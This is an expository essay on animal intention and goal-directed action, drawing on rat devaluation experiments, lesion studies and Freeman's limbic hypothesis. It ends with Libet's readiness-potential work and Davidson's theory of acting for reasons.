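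Blaisdell discusses more direct evidence about causal belief, which comes from comparing what rats conclude from seeing an event with what they conclude from producing it. He and his colleagues taught rats that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. A rat that later hears the tone might infer that the light came on, so food is likely. But if the rat produced the tone by pressing a lever, the tone is no evidence of the light. The rats looked for food less often after tones they had caused than after tones they had only heard. Other researchers have suggested a simpler explanation: a rat busy at the lever has less time to visit the food tray.

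### The chicks that chased their food away

Some behaviour looks purposive but fails when its consequences change. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, newly hatched at the start of the study, in a narrow runway with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved half as far as the chick for 20 of them and twice as far for the other 20.

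Suppose the cup is 20 centimetres ahead. In the first arrangement, when the chick walks 5 centimetres toward the cup, the cup moves back 2.5, leaving a gap of 17.5. The chick has to walk further than usual but gets there. In the second arrangement, the same 5 centimetres move the cup back 10, so the gap grows to 25. Here the chick can reach the food only by walking away from it. If it walks 5 centimetres the other way, the cup follows by 10 and the gap shrinks to 15.

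Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time. Hershberger also varied whether the cup moved alone or the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks succeeded on 99 per cent of trials with the cup alone and 94 per cent with the surroundings. When it moved twice as far as the chick, they succeeded on 35 per cent with the cup alone and 22 per cent with the surroundings. Some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell, so slowness or lack of interest doesn't explain the failures. With the motor off, the same chicks reached the cup almost every time.

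Hershberger still allowed that the chicks had intentions. He held that an animal has an intended perception, such as the cup looming larger, and that its legs automatically reduce the difference between that perception and what it sees. If someone reverses the effect of its movements, the same correction increases the difference. A thermostat would do the same if its heating switch were wired to an air conditioner, because the switch would stay closed as the room got colder. For Heyes and Dickinson, this is the problem with calling the approach intentional. The chick wants the food, but no belief about what approaching achieves seems to guide its legs.

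Their alternative explanation is Pavlovian. A signal that has reliably come before food attracts a hungry bird, whether or not approaching it does any good. Other researchers force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds had never approached or pecked at food. When a lit key signalled food, the chicks still went to it and made feeding movements, and they made drinking movements at a key that signalled water. Nobody had rewarded them for pecking, so reward could not have taught them to do it.

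One of Hershberger's chicks, though, walked sideways with its head up, apparently ignoring the cup, until a piece of glittering tape above the cup was straight in front of it. It then lowered its head and ate, and it succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. Most of the chicks that faced a moving cup alone also learned for a while to walk to the tape that marked the right spot, but then got worse as they turned toward the cup too early. These birds may have learned something about what worked but been unable to resist the sight of the food. If so, their failure shows which process controlled their behaviour, and they may still have had a belief about the consequences of their actions.

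### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Colin Allen, a philosopher, and Marc Bekoff, a biologist, thought the whole approach was too strict. They argued that nobody can test a claim about a belief in isolation, since a prediction may fail because some other assumption is wrong. They also thought the tests paid too little attention to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. One test, for example, used a food bowl that moved away when a chick walked toward it, which does not happen in nature.

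They objected that Hershberger's chicks reached food on about 30 per cent of trials even in the reversed runway. That might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching brings food, since people hold on to beliefs that are confirmed less often.

Heyes and Dickinson accepted the general point about testing and said they had made it themselves in 1990. Their thirsty rats showed how an experimenter could wrongly conclude that an action was not intentional. They offered the tests as practical guides, not as proofs. But they insisted there must be some conditions under which a scientist would reject an intentional explanation. Otherwise, people will go on attributing beliefs to anything that behaves suitably, including sunflowers that turn to the light.

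On persistence, they presented the record of one pigeon. A small visual stimulus had always signalled food, so the pigeon pecked at it. Under the omission schedule, every peck cancelled the food. After some trials without food, the stimulus lost its attraction, the pigeon stopped pecking, and the food returned. The stimulus then became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If partial success had sustained a belief that pecking brings food, rewards that followed pecks should have restored the pecking. Instead, food that arrived when the bird did not peck restored it.

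This argument is strong for the pigeon but applies less clearly to the chicks, since Hershberger explained their decline by a conflict between two places they wanted to be. Heyes and Dickinson also had a good answer to the complaint about ecology. Evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, so their behaviour there will look rational whether or not any reasoning lies behind it. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to change the usual consequences, as the odd runway does.

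Allen and Bekoff also argued that a belief might affect behaviour without any reasoning about means and ends, so an animal could have beliefs and still fail the test. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that this was possible, but asked how anyone could then distinguish such behaviour from behaviour that involves no belief. That is a fair demand for evidence, though some animals may still have beliefs the test cannot detect.

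Okasha also thinks the causal half of the criterion is too demanding. He argues that an animal may act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn "if I were to do this, I would get that". He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is so flexible and intelligent-seeming that no other explanation is feasible. His own example of the *Portia* spider shows a weakness in this standard, since the spider's detours seemed intelligent until someone ran the right experiment. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, would rather not fix a definition in advance. Chemists identified gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew about atoms, and revised the category as they learned more. Devaluation and contingency tests could likewise serve as provisional marks of goal-directed action that later work may replace.

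### Passing without planning

An animal can also pass a devaluation test without thinking ahead. Besides stored values and full models, Carvalho and colleagues describe a third option, the successor representation. This is a stored map of which future states tend to follow from the present one:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The sum runs over future steps t, starting from 0. The term 1(…) is 1 if the learner is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, γ makes later visits count for less, and E averages over the possible sequences of states. So M(s, s′) is the discounted time the learner can expect to spend in s′, starting from s, if it keeps behaving as usual. To get the value of s, the learner multiplies each M(s, s′) by the reward in s′ and adds up the results.

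The entry that connects pressing the lever with food is 0.5, so the value of pressing is 0.5 × 10 = 5. When the food becomes worthless, that value falls to 0.5 × 0 = 0. The learner stops pressing at once, as the model-based learner did, but without searching or imagining any sequence of events.

To tell the two learners apart, the experimenter has to change the route instead of the reward. Suppose a left lever opens a corridor leading to food worth 10, and a right lever opens one leading to food worth 4. With γ = 0.9, and the food one step beyond the corridor, both learners value left at 9 and right at 3.6. The experimenter then puts the animal directly into each corridor, where it finds that the two foods have swapped places. Back at the levers, a planner follows each route to its new end, gets 3.6 for left and 9 for right, and switches to the right lever. The other learner keeps choosing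 left until it has gone through the whole sequence again, because its stored map still connects the left lever with the better food. In a 2017 experiment of this kind, people adapted to both sorts of change, but did worse when the routes had changed than when the rewards had. This suggests that people rely partly on such maps.

In a one-step task, a map entry that connects pressing with food is arguably all the instrumental belief that Heyes and Dickinson's criterion requires, so the learner's action does depend on an outcome and its value. But passing the test once cannot establish that the animal planned.

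In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) distinguish two kinds of association. One runs from an outcome to a response, so that the thought of food prompts the animal to press a lever. The other runs from the response to its outcome, so that the animal considers pressing and then what it would bring. De Wit and Dickinson think the second matters more for choosing according to current needs, and that associations of these kinds can capture much of what people describe as acting on beliefs and desires. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recommends reporting which manipulation an animal responded to, instead of labelling its behaviour as wholly goal-directed or wholly habitual. That seems sensible, especially as the original definition required sensitivity to both the outcome's value and the contingency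 between response and outcome, and many experiments test only one.

### Beyond rats

Most of the evidence comes from rats. Mice also pass devaluation tests and, like rats, form habits more readily on interval schedules. Monkeys that have eaten their fill of one food choose objects that hide a different one, but in these tests a monkey may only be learning what each object is worth rather than what its own action causes. Children have been tested with touch-screen pictures that played cartoon clips. After experimenters had shown one clip until the children were bored with it, older toddlers touched its picture less, but the youngest, aged around two or under, did not.

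Among birds, scrub jays give the best evidence. Nicola Clayton and Dickinson let jays hide two kinds of food in different places, then fed them one kind until they were sated on it. The birds searched mainly where they had hidden the other kind, even when the experimenters had secretly emptied the stores. This is close to a devaluation test carried out without reward. Okasha describes related work in which jays delayed hiding food while other birds were watching, or chose concealed spots. This behaviour is harder to interpret because nobody had changed what the jays wanted.

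It would be rash to rank species on these results, because a fair comparison would need to test birds and rats on similar actions. The chicks and the pigeon failed on approaching and pecking, which birds tend to do anyway in response to signals of food, whereas the rats passed on lever pressing, an arbitrary action they had to learn. Nobody appears to have published a devaluation test on a salamander. Freeman's claim that salamanders act intentionally rests on their anatomy and their hunting, but a hunting salamander might be doing no more than Hershberger's chicks were.

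## Which brain structures intentional behaviour needs

Experimenters can test Freeman's claim that the ventral forebrain is necessary and sufficient for intentional behaviour by removing either that region or the neocortex. Surgeons have performed rough versions of both operations since the nineteenth century. The results fit neither half of his claim well, though one limbic structure, the amygdala, does matter for goal-directed action.

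### Goltz's dogs

In 1892 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz described three dogs from which he had removed almost the whole cerebrum. According to Theodor Ziehen's review in *Litteraturbericht* (1893), the first dog lived for 51 days, the second lived for 92, and Goltz killed the third, which was in good health, 18 months after its last operation.

The third dog walked round its cage tirelessly, and more briskly when it was hungry. If someone seized a hind paw, the dog growled and bit toward that side, though it usually missed the hand. When it hurt a leg, it limped on the other three. After a long time without food, it stuck out its tongue rhythmically and chewed at nothing. It swallowed milk and meat from a dish held in front of its mouth almost as a normal dog would, and spat out meat soaked in bitter quinine. But it never looked for food, and couldn't find food even when some was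 lying on its own body.

*The Significance of the Cortex* (Edinger, 1893) reports that the dog also learned almost nothing, apart from slowly regaining the ability to feed itself. Although someone lifted it out of its cage for feeding every day for 18 months, it snapped and bit each time, however hungry it was.

The dog is a poor example of minimal intentional behaviour. Hunger made it restless, but it did not search for food, and it didn't learn that the hands it was biting brought food. Even its walking may not have been self-started in Freeman's sense. Ziehen objected to calling the walking voluntary and thought that the decaying tissue was probably irritating lower brain centres.

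Freeman also seems to have been wrong about what the dog had lost. In *The emergence of mind and emotion in the evolution of neocortex*, he wrote that Goltz had removed the neocortex and left "an intact limbic core". Edinger, who examined the brain, found no such core. The cortex was reduced to remnants of the right hippocampus, a trace of olfactory cortex and a shrivelled membrane where the uncus, a fold on the inner side of the temporal lobe, had been. The fornix, the main bundle of fibres leaving the hippocampus, was gone. Part of the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, survived on the right, but only scraps survived on the left. The midbrain looked nearly normal.

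In the same article Freeman said that "complete decortication", which removes the hippocampus, the olfactory system and the striatum as well as the neocortex, abolishes all intentional behaviour. Goltz's dog was much closer to that condition than to the one Freeman thought it was in, so the case can't show that the limbic system is sufficient for intentional behaviour. Nor does it show that the limbic system is necessary, because the operation destroyed so much else that nobody can say which loss stopped the dog from searching.

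A later dog, described in Culler and Mettler's *Observations upon Conduct of a Thalamic Dog* (1934), did better at learning. It had lost its cortex, but its thalamus was intact. From the 11th day after surgery, Culler and Mettler paired a loud bell with a shock to its forepaw. Before this training, the dog had only moved its ears at the sound. By the last day of testing, it made the trained movement on 20 of 25 trials, and two more trials were doubtful. The dog had clearly learned something, but Pavlovian conditioning can produce this kind of response whether or not an animal has any idea of what the response achieves. The dog never ate or drank of its own accord, though it could smell, and it couldn't start or stop a movement suddenly.

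### Rats without a working neocortex

Freeman's other evidence for sufficiency came from rats under spreading depression. In Prague, Jan Bureš and Olga Burešová put potassium chloride on the surface of the brain, which set off waves that temporarily silenced the neocortex. Freeman noted that the limbic cortex and basal ganglia kept working, and that the rats lost their playfulness and social behaviour.

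The best-known result from this technique counts against his view. Bureš and Burešová trained rats with one hemisphere depressed. When they later depressed the other hemisphere instead, the rats behaved as if they had never learned the task. If the waves stayed in the neocortex, the limbic structures were working both times but had not stored enough to guide the animal. For those tasks, at least, the neocortex did something the limbic system could not do alone.

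*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) summarises what rats can do when they live permanently without their cortex. They climb, swim, groom, play, eat and defend themselves, and a casual observer might not notice anything wrong. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, and females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups, though not very well. These rats do as well as normal ones on several learning tests. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can use sight to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze.

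Decorticate rats have subtler losses. According to Shiller (2022), in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, they don't hoard food, have trouble with some complex tasks, and cannot reason abstractly about locations. They learn quickly to avoid an object that gives shocks, but they don't bury it in sawdust as normal rats do. That may only be because they move clumsily.

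Decorticate rats are Freeman's best evidence, since the usual operation spares most of the hippocampus and amygdala. A rat that finds food, avoids danger and looks after its young seems to have goals, but it could do much of this by instinct or habit, and nobody appears to have given decorticate rats a devaluation test.

### Acting without the limbic system

A different set of cases challenges Freeman's claim that the ventral forebrain is necessary for intentional behaviour. In *The thalamic rat* (1974), Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed nearly all the forebrain above the thalamus and hypothalamus from rats. When they rewarded simple movements with electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, the rats learned to make those movements more often.

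A defender of Freeman can reply that these rats learned without intending anything. The experimenters delivered the reward straight into the brain, so the rats didn't have to want or look for anything around them. A model-free learner would have learned the same thing.

This is a good reply, but it creates a problem for Freeman, who offered learning from the results of one's own actions as a sign of intent. If thalamic rats can learn this way without intent, a salamander's learning isn't enough to show intent either, and he needs further evidence about salamanders.

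Hunting does not require the cerebral hemispheres, at least in bony fish. In the 1880s the physiologist Isidor Steiner removed the hemispheres of such fish, and they still caught prey, told different foods apart and nearly always picked a red wafer out of a group containing several white ones. They seemed to differ from other fish only in being more impulsive and less cautious. In frogs the tectum, the roof of the midbrain, directs the strike at prey, and Merker reports that a frog's ability to step round a barrier on the way depends on signals to the tectum from the region just in front of it. Salamanders also have a tectum, so the slow approach to a worm that Freeman took as a sign of what a simple forebrain can do may depend more on the midbrain.

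Merker builds a general theory on such evidence. To decide what to do next, an animal has to combine information about where things are, what movements it can make and what its body needs. He argues that this happens in the upper brainstem, from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the thalamic region. The superior colliculus (the mammalian tectum) holds a map of possible targets in its upper layers and controls orienting movements from deeper ones. The periaqueductal grey, a column of cells beneath it, contributes information about the animal's needs. The cortex and other systems send competing signals, or "bids", for where to look and what to do, and the upper brainstem selects among them.

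Merker's most direct evidence is that electrically stimulating the midbrain or the thalamic region tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviour, such as exploring, feeding or defence, while stimulating further forward or back tends to produce only fragments of behaviour. He also draws on Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who reviewed about 750 epilepsy operations in which they had removed large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic without interrupting the patients' consciousness. Penfield and Jasper, though, didn't think that the upper brainstem worked independently of the cortex.

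Merker has shown that the brainstem can organise complicated movements, but not that it can pursue a goal alone. His decorticate rats kept their basal ganglia and basal forebrain, and he accepts that some of their behaviour depended on these. Goltz's third dog had a nearly normal midbrain and very little brain in front of it, though its thalamus was damaged too. It made plenty of organised movements but did not search for food.

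The human cases are also hard to interpret. Children with hydranencephaly have fluid where most of the cerebral hemispheres should be. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that some of them learned to turn on a toy by throwing a switch. Shiller remembers finding the case for their abilities very unconvincing, and points out that they can act on far less of the world than decorticate rats can. Throwing a switch is also the sort of response that a reward can reinforce into a habit. Experimenters could let such a child grow bored with the toy and then see whether the child still reached for the switch.

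Adults with amnesia are a clearer problem for Freeman, because he assigned the hippocampus such a large role in intentional behaviour. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus, the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still held conversations, did crosswords and helped around the house, and people who met him did not doubt that he did these things on purpose. He had trouble with longer projects because distractions made him lose track of what he was doing.

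His sense of what he wanted was also odd. In one experiment he ate most of a second dinner soon after the first. A person who has just eaten should value another dinner less, so this looks a little like failing a devaluation test. He may equally have forgotten the meal and felt no internal signal of fullness, but under both explanations he picked up the fork in order to eat.

Freeman's human evidence came from Alzheimer's disease, which destroys neocortex as well as the medial temporal lobe. Molaison's damage was far more selective. His case suggests that a person can act intentionally with very little hippocampus, but not that a person could do so after losing all the limbic structures.

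Insects have no limbic system. In 2017 Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and their colleagues let bumblebees watch a trained bee roll the furthest of three balls to a target for sugar water. When the observers took their turn, they mostly rolled the nearest ball, even when it was a different colour from the one the trained bee had used. They seem to have learned what the rolling was for. In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and his colleagues taught thirsty crickets that a cue signalled water, then let them drink their fill. Crickets with ordinary training then responded less to the cue, while those with much longer training went on responding. This closely resembles the 1982 result in rats, although the crickets' water followed a cue and did not depend on what they did.

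Freeman's claim was about vertebrates, so evidence from insects cannot refute it. But bees and crickets make it less likely that the limbic system itself is special, because another arrangement of neurons can apparently do a similar job.

### The circuit behind devaluation

In most of the cases above, nobody tested whether the animal's action depended on what it expected and wanted. Since the 1990s Balleine, Dickinson and their colleagues have tested this in rats by damaging one small area of the brain and then running devaluation and contingency tests.

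Researchers began with the prelimbic cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1998 that rats with damage there learned to press a lever but went on pressing after the food had lost its value. The rats also failed to notice when pressing no longer affected how much food they got. Laura Corbit and Balleine confirmed the first finding in 2003. In 2005 Sean Ostlund and Balleine found that the same damage did no harm if it came after training. The area therefore seems to help rats learn what an action produces, and other areas can use that knowledge later.

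One of these is the posterior dorsomedial striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that receives signals from the prelimbic cortex. Henry Yin and his colleagues reported in 2005 that rats with damage to this area failed both tests, whether the damage came before or after training. *Dopamine, psychosis and schizophrenia*, a 2018 review, describes goal-directed action as similarly dependent on the prefrontal cortex and associative striatum, and links its impairment to schizophrenia.

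The basolateral amygdala also matters. In a 2003 study by Balleine, Simon Killcross and Dickinson, rats without it learned to press for food, but neither devaluation nor contingency degradation had its normal effect on which action they chose. The amygdala probably supplies the current value of a particular outcome, such as a specific food rather than food in general.

The dorsal, or upper, part of the hippocampus seems unnecessary for intentional action, although early evidence suggested otherwise. In 2000 Corbit and Balleine damaged it in rats with electric current. The rats passed the devaluation test but didn't adjust when the link between pressing and food disappeared. This suggested that the hippocampus stores the causal belief that Heyes and Dickinson require alongside a desire. Two years later Corbit, Ostlund and Balleine repeated the operation with a toxin that kills nerve cells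 but spares fibres passing through, and the rats passed both tests. Damage to the entorhinal cortex, the gateway to the hippocampus, reproduced the original deficit. The electric current had evidently cut fibres running from the entorhinal cortex to somewhere else.

In 2020, Laura Bradfield, Balleine and their colleagues found that the hippocampus does matter early in training. When they silenced the dorsal hippocampus after only a little training, rats failed the devaluation test. After several more days of training, the rats passed even with the hippocampus silenced. The earlier experiments had tested rats too late to see this.

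Later work in mice links this finding to Freeman's argument from Alzheimer's disease. *Goal-Directed Action Is Initially Impaired in a hAPP-J20 Mouse Model* reports that mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition failed devaluation at first but not after further training. Mice with more inflammation in the CA1 region of the dorsal hippocampus did worse on the early test. Old age alone produced the same early failure in male mice. The article contrasts this early failure with the effects of damage to other regions, including the prelimbic cortex, the basolateral amygdala, the core of the nucleus accumbens, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the mediodorsal thalamus, which can impair goal-directed action even after many days of practice. So Alzheimer's-like damage can weaken a newly learned goal-directed action without removing the capacity for one.

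The hippocampus may contribute more to reaching a goal than to having one. *Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus* (2024) describes rats that ran to the more valuable of two zones in virtual reality. When the researchers silenced the intermediate region, the rats set off in poor directions and wandered, although the researchers judged that the rats still had a goal. When they silenced the dorsal region, the rats still headed for the better zone but took less efficient paths. These results give some support to Freeman's story about the second sniff, in which an animal needs a record of place to use what it smells, but they support the story's account of navigation more than its account of how a goal forms.

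There is less evidence from people, because damage is rarely confined to one area. In a 2017 experiment, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, were worse at choosing actions that suited their changed preferences. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that its vending machines, unlike the rat tests, went on delivering food after devaluation, in capsules. The patients didn't eat the food until later, but seeing it arrive could have reminded them what each machine gave, so the test did not isolate what they remembered.

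In 2025 Jacqueline Giovanniello, Kate Wassum and their colleagues traced the connections between two of these structures in mice. Rewards activated a pathway from the basolateral amygdala to the dorsomedial striatum, and this activity helped the mice learn what their actions produced. Chronic stress weakened this activity and activated a second pathway, from the neighbouring central amygdala to the same part of the striatum, which made the mice form habits sooner than usual. The amygdala can therefore shift behaviour toward or away from goal-directed control, depending on which of its parts is more active.

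Only some of this circuit is limbic. Nearly everyone includes the basolateral amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus in the limbic system. Most don't include the dorsomedial striatum, which also lies outside Freeman's ventral forebrain. Some anatomists include the prelimbic cortex because of its connections, but it belongs to the frontal cortex, not to the paleocortex that Freeman had in mind. If rats need the prelimbic cortex and the dorsomedial striatum to learn a goal-directed action, the ventral forebrain isn't sufficient for such learning.

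Decorticate rats have no prelimbic cortex, but that doesn't mean they would fail the devaluation test too, because a second brain injury can sometimes partly undo the effects of the first. A cat that has lost the visual cortex on one side ignores objects in the opposite half of its view, but in 1966 James Sprague found that damaging the superior colliculus on the other side partly restored its responses. The first injury had left the brain unbalanced, and the second reduced the imbalance. Shiller, drawing on Merker, suggests that something similar could explain why losing a piece of cortex sometimes seems to do more harm than losing all of it. A rat with no cortex might pass the devaluation test by relying on other circuits that the rest of the cortex normally suppresses, but only running the test would show whether it does.

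### Why "the limbic system" may not be one system

Freeman called the limbic system the organ of intentional behaviour, which assumes that it is a single organ. In 1878 the French surgeon Paul Broca gave the ring of cortex around the top of the brainstem the name "great limbic lobe", which described its shape. In 1937 James Papez attributed emotion to a loop through the hippocampus, the hypothalamus and the cingulate cortex, which lies above the fibres that join the two hemispheres. Paul MacLean added the amygdala and other areas, and in 1952 introduced the term "limbic system" for the whole.

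Later anatomists could not agree on what qualified a structure for membership. One proposed criterion was a connection with the hypothalamus. But better tracing methods showed that the hypothalamus has connections all the way from the neocortex to the spinal cord, so this criterion lets in far too much. Function didn't work either. The hippocampus turned out to matter much more for memory than for emotion, and areas outside the system turned out to matter for emotion. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has argued on these grounds that the concept explains little, and a 1992 review by Rolf Kötter and Niels Meyer found no sound empirical basis for it. Freeman himself ended up rejecting half of the traditional picture, since he concluded from the dogs and rats that the neocortex, and not the limbic system, is the organ of emotion. (Goltz's dog growled and bit, which Goltz took as a sign that it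 still had moods.)

Experiments on goal-directed action support the same conclusion. Damage to the basolateral amygdala produces a lasting failure, damage to the entorhinal cortex affects sensitivity to the contingency between action and outcome, and silencing the dorsal hippocampus has an effect that passes within days. These effects differ more than we would expect if the structures formed a single organ of intention. The structures constantly exchange signals, as Freeman said, but most parts of the brain do too.

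Freeman could still claim that goal-directed action in mammals needs the basolateral amygdala along with parts of the frontal cortex and basal ganglia. This narrower claim has good experimental support, but making it means giving up the idea that the oldest part of the forebrain can produce such action alone.

### What is in a salamander's forebrain

Freeman used the salamander to argue that the oldest part of the brain is enough for intentional behaviour. He relied on Herrick's description of its anatomy from 1948, when Herrick had to classify cells by their shape, position and connections. Researchers can now measure which genes are active in thousands of individual cells, group the cells by type and compare the types across species.

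Two atlases of the salamander forebrain appeared in 2022, one by Jamie Woych, Maria Antonietta Tosches and colleagues and the other by Katharina Lust, Elly Tanaka and colleagues. Both found cells that resemble those of the mammalian hippocampus and olfactory cortex, along with several familiar types of inhibitory neuron. Woych and colleagues also examined the dorsal pallium, the part of the forebrain roof where one might expect a forerunner of the neocortex. Its cells lacked the characteristics of neocortex and had more in common with the entorhinal cortex and the subiculum, an area next to the hippocampus that relays much of its output.

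The atlases support Freeman's account fairly well. He already had Herrick's description of a primordial hippocampus, and the atlases add a region resembling the entorhinal cortex, where the senses converge in Freeman's model. They also confirm that salamanders have no neocortex, so a salamander that passed a devaluation test would have done so without one.

The atlases give less support to the idea that salamanders preserve an early, basic brain. The forebrain looks simple in outward form but contains many distinct types of cell. Gerhard Roth and other researchers have also argued that salamander brains became simpler during evolution, probably in connection with the animals' unusually large genomes and cells. Salamanders are therefore a poor guide to what the first vertebrates with a forebrain could do.

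We also can't infer what cells do from their types alone, because similar cells can work in different circuits. Similar circuits can also develop from different cells. A 2025 study led by Fernando García-Moreno compared forebrain development in chicks, geckos and mice, and found that circuits which handle the senses in similar ways grow from cells born at different times and places. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Scrub jays, which search for the food they still want, also lack a six-layered neocortex. But they have a large and elaborate forebrain roof, so they don't support the view that the ventral part is enough.

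### Starting an action

Brain damage can also take away the impulse to act while leaving a person awake. In akinetic mutism, which often follows damage to the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides, patients lie with their eyes open and may follow people with their gaze, but they hardly move or speak, even though they aren't paralysed. In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who recovered and reported that she had understood what people said to her, but that she had nothing to say and her mind had felt empty.

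This seems to support Freeman if he meant Broca's limbic lobe, which included the cingulate cortex, but not if he meant the ventral forebrain, which doesn't include it. He used the two terms interchangeably. Damage to the midbrain, thalamus or basal ganglia can also cause akinetic mutism. Starting an action appears to depend on a loop through several of these areas, so that a break anywhere in the loop can prevent it.

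Electrical stimulation can produce something like the missing impulse. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and his colleagues stimulated the middle part of the cingulate cortex in two patients with epilepsy. Both felt that a challenge was coming and that they were determined to get through it, though nothing in the room required determination. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and his colleagues reported that weak stimulation of the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, gave some patients an urge to move a particular part of the body. A stronger current at the same place often made that part move.

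Conscious intention and movement can also each occur without the other. In a study published in 2009, Michel Desmurget, Angela Sirigu and their colleagues stimulated patients' parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain. The patients said that they wanted to move, and with more current they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move without noticing it. Like the hand movement that Penfield produced, these unnoticed movements weren't actions.

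In an experiment published in 1983, the physiologist Benjamin Libet tried to measure when a conscious intention occurs in ordinary action. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it while they watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and then to report where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. He also recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that builds up before a voluntary movement. For spontaneous movements, it began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but people reported first feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts to act about a third of a second before the person consciously intends to, although he thought the person could still veto the movement.

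Aaron Schurger and his colleagues offered a different explanation of the readiness potential in 2012. They supposed that the brain adds up a weak, steady push toward moving and a lot of random fluctuation, and that the person moves when the total reaches a threshold. In small steps of time Δt, the total x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is the steady push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, kx is a leak that pulls the total x back down, ξ is a fresh random number at each step, and c sets the size of the fluctuations. If I = 0.1 and k = 0.5, then without noise x would settle at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, where the push and the leak balance. If the threshold is 0.3, the push alone can't bring x to it, and the person moves only when a run of upward fluctuations carries x the rest of the way.

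Suppose a researcher lines up many trials at the moment of movement and averages backwards, as Libet did. Every trial ends with x at the threshold, so on average x must have been rising just before. The average shows a smooth build-up that looks like preparation, though on each trial the rise was mostly noise. On this account, the decision comes when x crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and near the time when people say they felt the urge.

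The model also made the new prediction that people told to move at once by a sudden click should respond fastest when x is already high. Schurger and his colleagues tested this, and the fastest responses did follow a slow drift in voltage like the readiness potential, even though nobody could have been preparing for a click at an unpredictable time. This undermines Libet's inference from an early change in voltage to an early decision. It doesn't prove that the model is right, and other researchers still think the readiness potential reflects real preparation.

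Neither account makes wrist-flexing unintentional. Libet's participants had agreed to flex their wrists before the recording began, so in Searle's terms they had a prior intention to do it at some point. They may have lacked a separate conscious decision to do it at that moment, but Searle's man who gets up and paces the room also acts without one. If intentional action required a conscious decision immediately beforehand, much of what people do on purpose would not qualify, including saying most of the words in a conversation.

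The requirement would be even harder to apply to other animals. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), a commentary on Merker, argues that nothing decorticate rats do seems to require reflective consciousness. The same is probably true of a normal rat that stops pressing a lever because the food has made it ill. Its pressing depends on what it expects and wants, and the circuit from the amygdala and frontal cortex to the striatum partly explains how. Lesion studies can't show whether this gives the rat a reason for what it does, in the sense that a person has one.

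## Acting for a reason, and whether animals can

Most philosophers who ask what it is to act for a reason still start from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. Suppose Larry goes to a barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called this kind of reason a primary reason. It pairs a desire (or some other favourable attitude) with a belief that the action will satisfy it. On his theory, Larry's primary reason both justifies the trip from Larry's point of view and causes it.

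Davidson required that a reason cause the action because a person can have reasons they don't act on. Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. That would have justified the trip too, even if Larry went only for the haircut. For Davidson, the haircut was Larry's reason because his desire for one, and his belief that he could get one from Gus, caused him to go.

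Some earlier philosophers denied that reasons could be causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought a cause had to be logically independent of its effect, and an intention isn't independent in this way, since an arm movement counts as intentionally signalling a turn only if the driver means to signal. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sunshine and the burn are separate things.

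Others have tried to pick out the real reason without mentioning causes. On their view, Mary ate the asparagus for her health if she would still have eaten it had it tasted bad, but not had it been unhealthy. A devaluation test gives the same kind of information about a rat, so it can help show what the rat was pressing for without settling whether reasons are causes.

### One movement under several descriptions

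In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man turned on the light intentionally, but he did not alert the prowler intentionally, because no belief or desire of his concerned a prowler. An action is therefore intentional only under a description. Davidson held that a bodily movement is an action only if it is intentional under at least one description.

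A rat that presses a lever also moves a metal bar, gets a pellet and adds one to the count on the experimenter's computer. Nobody thinks it intends to add to the count, but it is less obvious whether it intends to get the pellet. A rat that passes a devaluation test probably does. One that presses out of habit may not be pressing to get anything, and on Davidson's theory its pressing might then not be an action.

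### The climber who lets go

Davidson saw that a belief and a desire can cause the movement they justify without making it intentional. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. He had a reason to let go and the reason caused his grip to fail, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The theory therefore has to require that the reason cause the movement in the right way, and explain what that way is.

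In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally but didn't kill intentionally. A fairly simple repair for this case is to require that the death come about roughly as he planned.

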